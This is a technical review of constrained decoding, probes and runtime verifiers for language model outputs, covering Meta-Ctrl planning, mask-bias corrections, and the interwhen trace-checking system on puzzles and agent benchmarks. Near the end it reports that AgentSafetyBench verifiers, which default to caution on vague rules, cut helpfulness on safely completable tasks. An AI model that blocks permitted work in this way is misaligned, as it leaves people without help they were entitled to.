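A tracker might also correct a mistake about something the model had partly worked out. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) had six models follow the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the candidates would.

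The value that the probe recovered was the model's own second choice, so this result doesn't show that the models had knowledge that never reached their output. The probe did no better than the model's output scores for any of the six models.

Suppose the variable is 7, and the model gives 5 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2. A verifier that can detect only that 5 is wrong can forbid it, which raises the probability of 7 to 0.6. The most likely answer is now 7 because the model already ranked it above 9. A tracker that has recorded the value as 7 could write it into the output even if the model had given it almost no probability. Both corrections can produce the same answer, so the answer alone does not show how much the model contributed.

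Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example showing that a probe's success on a model's errors doesn't prove that information was lost between the activations and the scores. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's score for answer 0 is always 0, and its score for answer 1 is $Z - 2$, which is either $-2$ or $-1$. The model therefore always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z$ is 1. If its activations contain $Z$, a probe can be right on every one of these errors. But $Z$ can also be read from the second score, so the scores have lost no information about it.

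They looked for missing information of this kind in Pythia-1.4B, a small model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. The prompts paired names with tasks and then asked for one name's task. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, a probe of the final activation identified the right task in 14.0 percent of cases, and a similar classifier that used only the output scores identified it in 18.1 percent. The difference could be due to chance. The right task was the model's second choice in only 43 of the 193 cases, so ruling out the first choice would usually not have corrected the answer.

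A further experiment steered Pythia's activations towards either the correct answer or the answer a probe had read from them. Steering towards the correct answer is similar to what a tracker could do, because the answer comes from outside the model. Steering towards the probe's answer uses only what the probe can find in the model, although the probe needed training on labelled examples.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired by steering to the correct answer | Repaired by steering to the probe's answer | Repaired by steering in a random direction |
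|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering to the correct answer repaired 80 percent of the errors, but steering to the probe's answer repaired only 19 percent. Outside information can evidently fix many errors where the probe could not find the right answer in the model. By the end of training, steering to the probe's answer repaired 64 percent, so the activations contained enough information to correct most errors. We can't tell from these totals how much of the increase came from more accurate probes and how much from the model responding more readily to steering.

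Steering can also make right answers wrong, so repairs have to be weighed against this damage. At training step 8,000, steering the model to the probe's answer lowered accuracy on all trials from 25.5 to 23.8 percent. At the end of training, it raised accuracy from 32.3 to 75.3 percent.

The names and tasks were written in the prompt, so the model only had to find the right pair. The evidence is weaker for states that the model has to compute. In a test about objects in boxes, probes read the original contents with 54 to 87 percent accuracy, but the contents after the changes with at most 29 percent accuracy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models do not update the state token by token. On ordinary Python programs, probes of four code models were no better at finding a variable's final value than guessing among the values present. In the model with the clearest results, steering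 towards the probe's answer repaired 49 percent of the errors, but steering towards wrong content repaired 33 percent. A successful repair there is therefore weak evidence that the model already held the right value.

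## Household plans: legal steps that achieve nothing

Masking kept language models from making illegal chess moves, but they still lost nearly every game. Similarly, a household robot can complete every step of a plan to wash the dishes and still leave them dirty. *Meta-Ctrl* includes the goal in the rules and favours steps from which the plan can probably still reach it.

### Two automata for one plan

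One published task is to put a mug, a cup and a pot in a dishwasher. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, planned to grab the mug and put it straight into the closed dishwasher. With Meta-Ctrl, the same model opened the dishwasher first.

Meta-Ctrl uses two automata. One reads tokens and enforces the syntax, so the plan must be well-formed data that names only known actions and objects in the scene. The other, the state tracker, reads whole actions such as `OPEN(dishwasher)` and enforces the semantic rules, which depend on the situation. Its state records where the robot is, what it is holding, which containers are open, which appliances are plugged in or running, and which goals the plan has met. The tracker accepts only plans that meet every goal written into it.

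A single automaton that tracked both the text and the house would need a state for every combination of a position in the text and a situation in the house. For a typical task, that is 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. The two separate automata have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes. They can work separately because the situation in the house changes only when an action is complete.

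### Weighting a step by the chance of success

As before, $\pi(z \mid h)$ is the model's probability for the next token. Let $C$ be the event that the finished plan satisfies both automata. Meta-Ctrl scores each token by

$$\pi(z \mid h)\; P(C \mid h, z)$$

The second factor is the chance that the plan will succeed if the model writes $z$ and then continues in its usual way.

Suppose a robot with one hand has to put a mug into a closed dishwasher, and it needs an empty hand to open the door. The shortest plan has three actions: open the dishwasher, grab the mug, put it in. A robot that grabs the mug first must put it down, open the door and pick it up again before putting it in, for a total of five actions. Opening the dishwasher and grabbing the mug are both legal first actions. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each action as a single unit.

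| First action | Model's probability | Chance of success, at most three actions | Final probability | Chance of success, at most five actions | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the mug | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Open the dishwasher | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With a limit of three actions, grabbing the mug leads to a dead end, so the rule excludes it. A mask that checks whether a solution still exists would do the same, as the solver did for the laptop. With a limit of five, such a mask would permit both actions and leave their probabilities at 0.70 and 0.30, whereas the rule favours opening the dishwasher because the plan is then more likely to succeed.

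Nobody can calculate the exact chance of success for a large language model, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of all successful continuations. Meta-Ctrl estimates it with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model trained on plans that the language model wrote. This model is simple enough that Meta-Ctrl can combine it with the automata and work backwards from the end of the plan, which may have up to 40 actions. If the automata allow no way to finish, the estimate is exactly zero. A poor estimate can therefore make the system choose a clumsy plan, but not one that breaks the encoded rules.

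### What the model added to the search

The main tests used two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In each, the model had to write either a list of actions or a list of subgoals, which are conditions to bring about in order. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of plans that achieved the goal, followed by the percentage that ran without a failed step.

| Method | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
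|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 21.3 / 23.6 | 48.8 / 58.0 | 10 / 16 | 22 / 29 |
| Llama with a syntax mask | 1.4 / 97.3 | 0.0 / 96.0 | 12 / 20 | 19 / 31 |
| Search through the automata, no language model | 83.8 / 93.1 | 72.5 / 79.0 | 31 / 77 | 52 / 64 |
| Llama with a mask for dead ends | 81.7 / 87.5 | 88.7 / 92.6 | 33 / 85 | 38 / 51 |
| Llama with untrained estimates of success | 90.7 / 97.7 | 88.4 / 93.2 | 36 / 89 | 41 / 59 |
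| Full Meta-Ctrl, with trained estimates | 90.4 / 97.7 | 89.9 / 93.5 | 34 / 89 | 36 / 66 |

The full system raised Llama's success rate on VirtualHome action plans from 21.3 to 90.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger model, scored 87.9 percent on its own. A simple search with no language model scored 83.8 percent, so most of the success came from the automata. Llama added about 7 points on this task set and 16 to 17 on VirtualHome subgoals. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, the search alone did better than every version that included Llama.

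Changing the language model made little difference to the assisted score. Alone, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B solved 50.8 and 47.5 percent of the VirtualHome action tasks, more than twice as many as Llama. With the automata and untrained estimates, Qwen and Llama both scored 90.7 percent and Gemma scored 89.4.

The untrained estimates treat every action as equally likely, yet they worked about as well as the trained ones. Some tasks require actions that Llama almost never generates. `SLEEP` and `PLUGIN` never appeared in about 100 million tokens of its sample plans. An estimate based on those plans assigns these actions almost no probability and so lowers the score of necessary steps.

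### Why a syntax mask produced empty plans

With the syntax mask alone, 97.3 percent of the VirtualHome action plans ran, but only 1.4 percent achieved their goals. A plan counted as having run if none of its steps failed, so a plan that did almost nothing had few chances to fail.

In one VirtualHome subgoal task, the goal was to turn on a light. With the syntax mask, Llama wrote that the character should be next to the light and then ended the plan. The character was already next to the light, so the simulator ran the plan successfully, but the light stayed off. With Meta-Ctrl, the plan was for the light to be plugged in and then switched on.

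The system used greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Suppose that, after the first subgoal, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to starting an explanation in English, 0.06 to closing the list and 0.04 to adding another subgoal. The mask forbids the explanation, so greedy decoding closes the list. Meta-Ctrl's rule would give closing the list a score of zero because the light is still off.

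The syntax mask did not have this effect on BEHAVIOR action plans, where success rose from 10 to 12 percent and only 20 percent of the plans ran.

### Rules that do not match the house

The researchers also tested Fast Downward, a classical planning program that uses no language model. They gave it the benchmark's formal description of what each action requires and changes, which is more information than Meta-Ctrl's automata contain. It found a plan for nearly every problem it received, but only 47.2 percent of its VirtualHome plans and 13 percent of its BEHAVIOR plans achieved the goal in the evaluation.

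The planner's plans were correct according to its description of the environment. They failed where that description differed from the simulated environment, or where the description's language could not express the full goal. The search through Meta-Ctrl's automata also used no language model but did much better, so the rules made a large difference.

*Meta-Ctrl* concludes that a list of constraints handles incomplete knowledge better than a complete model of the world. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the researchers wrote their automata with the evaluation in mind. For instance, their list of VirtualHome actions omits some that the official evaluator accepts but cannot execute.

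Meta-Ctrl's rules rejected 17 of the 100 reference action plans in the BEHAVIOR benchmark. One rule forbids opening a bucket because it has no lid, but some reference plans open buckets. When the rules make a task impossible, Meta-Ctrl enforces only the syntax.

VirtualHome's prompts also give the planner more of the information it needs than BEHAVIOR's do. They list properties such as whether an object opens or has a plug, and 82 percent of the preconditions in the reference plans follow from the prompt, compared with 24 percent for BEHAVIOR. The researchers filled some of BEHAVIOR's gaps from a public catalogue of objects. Meta-Ctrl raised the share of BEHAVIOR action plans that executed from 16 to 89 percent, but the share that succeeded rose only from 10 to 34 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84 percent without help.

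A third benchmark, Watch-And-Help, has 100 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B solved none of them alone, and only one of its plans ran. With Meta-Ctrl, all 100 plans ran and 47 achieved the whole goal. The other 53 presumably met the goals in the automaton. If so, those goals differed from the ones the evaluator checked.

On a real robot arm, the tracker's starting state comes from a camera, so the guarantee also depends on what the camera software recognises. In 60 attempts at three tasks, every Meta-Ctrl plan was valid and 51 attempts succeeded. Llama on its own produced three valid plans, two of which succeeded.

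### How masking changes the odds of whole outputs

The rule also corrects a less visible fault of masking. Suppose someone asks a robot for milk when the fridge is already open. The model writes an action as a verb and then an object. It gives "open" a probability of 0.80 and "grab" 0.20. After "open", it gives "fridge" 0.95 and "drawer" 0.05. After "grab", it always writes "milk". The only illegal action is opening the fridge again.

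| Action | Model's probability | Legal actions rescaled | Masking one word at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fridge | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Open drawer | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Grab milk | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The model assigns grabbing the milk five times the probability of opening the drawer, but with the mask, the system opens the drawer four times as often as it grabs the milk. Both verbs are legal at first, so the mask leaves "open" at 0.80. After the model writes "open", the mask blocks "fridge" and moves all of that word's probability to "drawer".

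Write $\pi(y)$ for the model's probability of a whole output $y$, $Z$ for the total probability of all legal outputs, and $\alpha_t$ for the feasible mass at step $t$. Then

$$\text{rescaled: } \frac{\pi(y)}{Z}, \qquad \text{masked: } \frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

$Z$ is the same for every output, so dividing by it keeps the model's relative preferences. The product in the second formula differs between outputs. For the drawer it is $1 \times 0.05$, and dividing by it raises 0.04 to 0.80. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through points where the model gave high probability to forbidden continuations.

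Multiplying each word's probability by its exact chance of success would correct this. If the model continues without help, it will write a legal action with probability 0.05 after "open" and 1 after "grab". The scores in the third column of the table are therefore $0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and $0.20 \times 1 = 0.20$.

### Ways to restore the model's preferences

Redrawing whole outputs until one is legal gives exactly the right proportions, but it can take thousands of attempts, as in the blocks example. Other methods estimate the chance of success or correct the result while the model writes.

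Park and colleagues introduced *grammar-aligned decoding* in 2024. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the algorithm starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them when a sample reveals an illegal continuation. In the milk example, it lowers the estimate for "open" from 1 to 0.05 after finding that "fridge" is illegal, then draws its next sample in the right proportions. Longer outputs have many more errors to find, and *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that the algorithm must find each one before it can remove it.

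*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for controlling language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) combined it with masking. The 2025 system extends each particle with a permitted token and multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass at that step. At intervals, it draws a new set of particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights.

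With 100 particles in the milk example, about 80 begin with "open" and 20 with "grab". After the second step, each of the 80 has a weight of 0.05 and each of the 20 a weight of 1. The totals are 4 and 20, so the drawer again gets one sixth of the weight. The weights can also include checks too slow to run on every possible token, such as running the code.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) backtracks when the mask removes much of what the model was likely to write. In one example, a programmer needs the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a Python library. The model gives `matrix_rank` the highest probability, 57.44 percent, but that function does not exist in version 2.0. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second at 19.21 percent. The mask permits the first token, `matrix`, because other function names also begin with it, and then forbids `rank`. The most likely result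 is then `matrix_power`, which does something else and originally had a probability of 0.20 percent.

After finding the error, AdapTrack recalculates the probability of the earlier token, `matrix`. Without `matrix_rank`, that probability falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. AdapTrack therefore keeps the token with a probability of about 0.91 percent (0.55 divided by 60.46), and otherwise goes back and chooses another.

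*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a token budget. Under an ordinary mask, a model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, because it could always close them later. The endless arithmetic in the game script was a similar failure. The paper's mask permits a token only if the model can still finish within the budget. The method works forward to find the automaton's current state and backward from the end to find which states can still finish in time. This mask alone would not help with the milk, because both verbs can lead to a legal action. A second version adds a hidden Markov model, as Meta-Ctrl does.

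*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) describes SHIM, which uses information the masking software already has. A small classifier takes the parser's state, the partly written symbol and the proposed token, and estimates the chance that the output will end up grammatical. It is trained on 1,000 of the language model's own outputs for each grammar.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost |
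|---|---|---|
| Grammar-aligned decoding | Approaches the right proportions as samples accumulate | May need thousands of samples before it starts to converge |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Approaches the right proportions as the number of particles grows | Generates several outputs at once |
| AdapTrack | Right proportions, given the errors found so far | Discards and rewrites text |
| Token-budget mask | Every output obeys the rules within the budget | About 10% slower than no mask; the rules must fit a finite automaton |
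| Token-budget mask with a hidden Markov model | The same | 3 to 10 times slower than no mask, plus training |
| SHIM | Grammatical output from the underlying mask, but no guarantee about proportions | Training for each grammar; almost no extra time afterwards |

### Whether the correction improves the answers

Özgü and colleagues compared SHIM, masking and grammar-aligned decoding on 14 small grammars for formulas, using Mistral 7B. They measured how far each method's outputs were from the model's own preferences among legal outputs. The simpler of SHIM's two full classifiers came closer than masking on 12 grammars. It averaged 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for grammar-aligned decoding. Grammar-aligned decoding was further off than masking on 11 grammars, but the researchers had stopped it after 100 samples because it took so much computation. They did not test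 whether the outputs were correct.

The right proportions are useful only if the model's preferences are good, and the missing `SLEEP` and `PLUGIN` actions show that they may not be. Loula and colleagues give the best evidence that the correction helps. They tested their system on four tasks, including data science code and database queries, and report that it let small open models beat models more than eight times larger. Methods whose outputs were closer to the target distribution also tended to perform better.

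Other gains were smaller. Dang and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary masking on a test of function calls, in which a model fills in the arguments for a piece of software, using four particles for each method. Ordinary masking produced valid calls 95.3 percent of the time, and both of their methods always did. Accuracy rose only from 69.3 to 70.5 percent with the largest hidden Markov model. AdapTrack improved on masking by up to 8 percent on HumanEval and 6 percent on MBPP. It improved on masking by up to 39 percent on real code that used functions from an old version of a library, the kind of problem it was built for.

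Sequential Monte Carlo can also make results worse. In *GrammarRL* (2026), it scored 0.236 with ten particles on a test called Gloss, while ordinary greedy decoding scored 0.339. GrammarRL's own model, which is trained in advance so that it needs only one pass under the mask, scored above 0.55.

### Good planners that rank legal actions badly

All these methods rely on the probabilities the model gives to legal actions, including ones it would not have chosen. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) tested whether a model that writes valid plans also gives valid actions higher probabilities than invalid ones.

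Copies of Gemma 2 9B were trained on plans for Blocksworld and for a simple delivery problem with packages and an aeroplane. Some were trained on efficient plans from the planner Fast Downward, some on random walks (sequences of random legal actions, with the final state as the goal), and some on random walks that never returned to an earlier state. On new problems of the same size, the models reached the goal about 99 percent of the time.

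The researchers then stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action and compared the model's probabilities for them. A model passed only if it ranked every valid action above every invalid one.

| Training plans | Passed, Blocksworld | Passed, deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 4% |

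The models could therefore write valid plans without ranking valid actions well. Those trained on efficient plans gave nearly all the probability to the action they chose and almost none to any other, valid or not. This is reasonable, since their training never rewarded legal but useless actions. The test is also strict, because a single misplaced action fails it. But if a tracker blocks such a model's first choice, the remaining probabilities are a poor guide to which actions are legal, let alone useful.

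The models' activations contained some of the missing information. Probes on the middle and later layers distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, whichever plans the model had learned from. Emami and colleagues did not test whether the models used this information when choosing an action. Probes for individual facts were less reliable. They could detect whether the hand was empty but were poor at identifying which block was on which.

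The ranking of the models reversed on larger problems, which had 6 to 10 blocks instead of 3 to 5. Models trained on ordinary random walks still wrote fully legal plans 51 to 72 percent of the time but never reached the goal. Models trained on efficient plans reached it in 59 percent of problems with six blocks and 6 percent of problems with ten.

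## Reasoning models interrupted by verifiers

A household plan is a short list of actions that a program can read directly. Before answering, a *reasoning model* writes a long text, its *trace*, in which it tries ideas, drops some and returns to others. The steps a tracker needs are scattered through the trace, and the model may retract any of them a paragraph later.

The simplest approach is to ignore the trace and check the answer. The planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and others proposed this in 2024 as LLM-Modulo. The model writes a complete solution, verifiers look for errors, and the model tries again with their criticism until a solution passes or the attempts run out. The model generates a whole trace before each check, even if it makes a mistake in the third line. If the model is an agent that issues refunds, a check at the end may also come too late to stop a wrong one.

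Kambhampati is also one of the researchers behind interwhen, which moves the checks into the trace. Bhat and colleagues call this approach LLM-Process-Modulo.

### How interwhen reads an unfinished trace

In the puzzle experiments, the checking works like this:

1. The software counts the paragraph breaks in the trace and starts a check after every 40.
2. It copies the trace so far into a second run of the same model, with a prompt that asks for the current state in a fixed format. The main run keeps writing in the meantime.
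3. Verifiers check the extracted state. If a value they need is missing, nothing happens.
4. If a verifier finds a violation, the software stops the main run and discards everything written since it made the copy. It then adds a message about the error, and the model continues from there.
5. The software allows five such corrections. If the model needs more, the system returns "No solution".

A trace without errors takes no longer than usual because the model doesn't wait for the checks, although the second runs use extra tokens. Only actions that change data have to wait. For example, one rule for an online shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original source of payment. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the software holds the command until a verifier has compared the refund account with the original source of payment.

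Any check in the middle of a trace may wrongly flag a tentative idea as a mistake. In a logic-grid puzzle, for example, a model may assume that the cat lives in house 1 just to see whether this leads to a contradiction. For these puzzles, interwhen prompts the model for the assignments "that I'm sure of", but the general instructions above that prompt call for every inference, however tentative. A check on the finished answer avoids the problem, since by then the model has settled on its assignments.

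### One wrong turn in a maze

In one set of puzzles, the model gets a maze drawn in text characters and a question such as how many right turns there are on the path from the start to the exit. The following example is invented, but its messages follow interwhen's templates.

Suppose the path goes one square down the page, two squares to the right and one more square down. It contains one right turn, at the second corner. The first corner is a left turn, because the page's right-hand edge is on the left of a person walking down the page. A model that confuses the page's right with the walker's right will count two right turns.

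A check begins just after the model makes this mistake at the first corner. A second run receives the trace and a prompt that starts "Let me output the current steps I have traced so far". The run lists the start and exit, then each move with its coordinates, direction, type of turn and running count. The verifier replays these moves on the real grid, checks for walls, impossible coordinates and mislabelled turns, and finds that step 2 is a left turn.

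The software cuts the main trace back to the point where it made the copy, then adds a few sentences, beginning "Wait, I made an error at Step 2", that describe the error and say the path needs retracing. The original mistake came before that point, so it stays in the trace. The model reads the mistake followed by the correction, and may then retrace the path and correctly count one turn of each kind.

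If a later check finds that the path has reached the exit without errors, the software adds another message that confirms the path is correct, restates the number of turns and ends the reasoning. The model then only has to choose the matching option.

All this depends on the second run listing the moves correctly. Bhat and colleagues compared about 12,000 extracted maze states with the true ones and found five wrong and 15 missing. In the agent experiments, the software read the details of 14,587 commands without a model and made no mistakes. A small model extracted 398 further values from customers' messages, also without error, although a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate just under 1 percent.

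### How errors and repairs balance

Bhat and colleagues also ask when feedback helps if the extractor is sometimes wrong. They model the trace as either compliant (currently breaking no rule) or in error, with fixed probabilities of switching between the two at each step.

Let $e$ be the probability that a compliant trace goes wrong at the next step, and $r$ the probability that a trace in error recovers by itself. In the long run, the two kinds of move balance. If $q$ is the share of steps at which the trace is compliant, then $qe = (1-q)r$, so

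$$q = \frac{r}{e+r}$$

With an error rate of 0.1 and a recovery rate of 0.05, the bare model is compliant one third of the time.

Suppose a verifier catches 90 percent of errors and its message leads to a repair half the time. The errors it misses still have a 5 percent chance of recovery, so the overall recovery rate rises to $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.455$. If a compliant trace still has a 0.9 chance of staying compliant, the long-run compliant share is $0.455 / (0.1 + 0.455)$, or about 0.82.

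| Steps after a compliant start | Compliant without feedback | Compliant with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Long run | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The benefit is small at first and grows with the length of the trace. These figures describe the trace at a given step, so 82 percent is not the share of traces that are free of errors throughout. The chance of ten steps without an error is 35 percent with or without feedback, because feedback here shortens errors but doesn't prevent them.

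False alarms reduce the benefit of a verifier. Suppose the verifier also objects to 20 percent of compliant steps, and the trace stays compliant after only 40 percent of these objections. The chance of staying compliant falls from 90 to 80 percent, and the long-run compliant share falls from 82 to 69 percent. That is still much better than the one third without a verifier. But a model that recovers from half of its errors by itself is compliant 83 percent of the time, and the same verifier lowers this to 71 percent. The better a model is at correcting itself, the more reliable a verifier has to be to help.

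Bhat and colleagues estimated the probabilities from real runs for two rules in a customer service benchmark. The bare model broke a rule with probability 0.45 per step and never recovered. The verifier caught every violation without false alarms, and each of its messages led to a repair. From these values, the formula predicts long-run compliance of 0 for the bare model and 0.69 with feedback. The measured rates were higher, at 0.62 for the bare model and 1.00 with feedback, partly because real conversations are short. The software also blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, which may explain why no violations remained. Bhat and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts the direction of the change, which it did here.

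### Checking the trace or checking the answer

The puzzle experiments used a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, a fairly small open model. Checking a single trace raised the model's accuracy on mazes from 88.5 to 97.7 percent, while using a third more tokens. On SpatialMap, which asks about the positions of objects on a map, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 84.7 percent with about 50 percent more tokens. Letting the model write four answers and pick the best one used four times as many tokens and hardly helped on either task.

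To test whether the timing of the checks matters, the researchers also ran the model in a loop that applied interwhen's verifiers only to finished answers. The table compares this loop with interwhen, with up to four attempts for each. Percentages in brackets show token use relative to the bare model.

| Task | Bare model | Finished answers checked | Trace checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 88.5% | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) |
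| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) |
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) |
| Largest logic-grid puzzles | 79.2% | 97.4% (145%) | 99.5% (117%) |
| Programs in the language Lean | 56.1% | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) |

The first two rows are not a fair test of LLM-Modulo, although they look like the best argument for checking the trace. The answer-only loop used almost exactly as many tokens as a single attempt, so it must have accepted nearly every answer the first time, including the wrong ones. A finished maze answer is only the letter of an option, which evidently gave the verifiers little to check. The trace contains the path, which a program can check. Requiring the path with the answer and checking both might have found many of the same errors as checking the trace.

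In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and a program can check the finished answer perfectly. Both methods reached 99.5 percent, but interwhen used a third fewer tokens because the software ended the reasoning as soon as it found a correct expression in the trace. On the Lean programs, checking the trace was clearly better with a similar amount of compute. The verifier there was a compiler, whose messages came with hints about Lean's syntax.

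Some messages also clarify what the question means. After a wrong count on SpatialMap, the message may specify that "north" means exactly north and excludes northeast. A model that counted the northeastern objects may have reasoned correctly from a different reading of "north". The gain on such a question comes from a clarification that the model never received when it ran without the verifier.

About 15 percent of SpatialMap questions still didn't get a correct answer. The accuracy figures don't separate wrong answers from "No solution" outputs, a difference that would matter to a user.

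### What each layer of telecom rules contributed

The largest gains were on *τ²-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent handles support requests for a telecom company. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the company's written policy into verifier code for about $2. In one version of the method, Claude also wrote a formal specification of each rule and a proof that the code matches it, so a person only has to check the specifications against the policy, not the code. The researchers did this for all 20 telecom rules and found no mismatches.

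The table shows the results for Qwen3 when the agent had all the customer's information and could use every tool itself.

| Checks | What they supply | Success rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 32.17% | 100% |
| Policy | The written rules, as code | 42.11% | 117% |
| Policy and traces | Rules the benchmark enforces but the policy omits or misstates | 71.10% | 97% |
| Policy, traces and request | A list of the actions that the customer's request requires | 87.70% | 97% |
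| Request only | The same list, without the other rules | 38.67% | 112% |

The policy rules raised the score by 10 points. This gain comes closest to measuring correction alone, because the agent was already supposed to follow the policy and the rules gave it little new information.

The second layer added 29 points and gave the agent information it could not have gotten otherwise. The researchers ran the bare model on ten tasks, looked for recurring failures and added the missing rules to the policy. For example, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. An agent that added 1 GB would obey the policy but fail the task, however well it reasoned. The published results lack a useful comparison, a run that gives the bare model the corrected policy as text.

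The third layer is a small model that reads the customer's request and lists the actions it calls for. The system then checks that the agent has taken them all before the conversation ends, which prevents the agent from stopping early. Adding this layer to the other two raised the score by 17 points. Bhat and colleagues took the list from the request, not from the benchmark's answers. But the benchmark partly tests whether the agent can work out what a request requires, and in this version a second model does some of that work.

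The layers also depend on each other. The list of actions raised the score by only 6.5 points by itself. The paper's summary of its additional experiments credits the 87.70 percent to the policy and request checks, but the detailed results show that the rules from the traces were also in use.

Bhat and colleagues state that the ten tasks behind those rules belonged to a training set separate from the evaluation tasks. However, they report results on 114 tasks and in one place describe these as all the telecom tasks, so it is unclear where the other ten came from. Overlap alone could not explain much of the gain. Even if all ten were among the 114 and the system with the first two layers solved every one, it would still have solved about 68 percent of the other 104.

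The similarity of the tasks matters more. *τ²-Bench* generates them from a small set of reusable building blocks, so ten tasks can reveal conventions that apply to many others. A company could learn conventions from its own support requests and benefit in the same way. But the score then shows how well the system does after someone has studied the benchmark. Some of the conventions may even have been mistakes. According to EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, the documentation page of a testing tool, a newer release of the benchmark includes more than 75 task fixes.

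The agent did worse when it had to guide a simulated customer through some of the steps. In this setting, the full set of checks raised Qwen3's score from 24.56 to 55.26 percent. A verifier can stop the agent from sending a bad command, but it can't control what the customer does.

### Travel bookings, where the rules helped less

Bhat and colleagues also tested stronger models on travel tasks from VitaBench, in which an agent books hotels, trains and flights to suit a customer's plans and preferences. With verifiers, GPT-5.4 improved only from 55.0 to 57.7 percent. Results for other models suggest that something other than GPT-5.4's capability explains the small gain.

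| Model | Telecom, without and with checks | Failures removed | Travel, without and with checks | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% and 84.3% | 70% | 17.0% and 23.0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 71.5% and 94.7% | 81% | 23.5% and 27.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not reported | | 55.0% and 57.7% | 6% |

On travel tasks, the checks removed about the same small share of failures for all three models. GPT-5.4 gained fewer points mainly because it had fewer failures to begin with. The two smaller models improved greatly on telecom, so the gains depended much more on the task than on the model.

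VitaBench has no written policy to turn into code, so the verifiers had to work from each customer's wishes about price, timing or weather. A program can't judge those as easily as it can check a 2 GB limit. The gains are small enough that chance may account for part of them.

Verifiers can also make a model less helpful when the rules are vague. AgentSafetyBench tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, and its guidance includes general warnings, such as not to use a tool before obtaining the necessary information. With verifiers based on this guidance and on each request, Qwen3's safety score rose from 48.75 to 72.31 percent, but its helpfulness on tasks it could have completed safely fell from 98.24 to 89.26 percent. Bhat and colleagues explain that their verifiers choose caution when a rule is unclear.

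### Rules that rewrite the reasoning

interwhen leaves the model's mistake in the trace and adds a message after it. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026), in *Answer Engineering*, describe a system that removes the mistake, so the model continues as if it had never made it.

They tested it on a medical question about sudden hearing loss in one ear. The loss may be conductive, where something blocks sound from reaching the inner ear, or sensorineural, where the inner ear or its nerve is damaged. Sudden sensorineural loss is urgent, and doctors usually treat it with steroids. Two tuning fork tests help distinguish the two types. In the Weber test, the fork touches the forehead, and the sound seems louder in the affected ear if the loss is conductive and in the healthy ear if it is sensorineural. The Rinne test compares hearing through air with hearing through bone. A positive result in the affected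 ear means that it hears better through air, which points away from conductive loss.

The system watches the text for patterns and has four kinds of rule. "Replace" rules correct terminology, "after" rules insert a required statement once a certain idea has appeared, "force" rules ensure a required element is present, and "avoid" rules forbid a continuation. When an "avoid" rule applies, the system goes back to the start of the affected passage, has the model produce alternatives and keeps the most probable one that breaks no rule. If none is acceptable, it inserts a prewritten sentence.

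In one published case, a patient had lost hearing in the left ear and heard the Weber test tone more loudly in the right. The model began to write that this suggested a conductive loss. The rule rejected the sentence at that point, and the new version said that the result indicated "that the left ear is worse".

If the trace consists of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$ and the faulty passage runs from $x_i$ to $x_j$, the edit produces

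$$x_1 \dots x_{i-1}\; c\; x_{j+1} \dots x_t$$

where $c$ is the replacement. The software then recomputes the model's internal record of the text from position $i$ onwards. The next token has the same probabilities as it would if the model had written $c$ itself.

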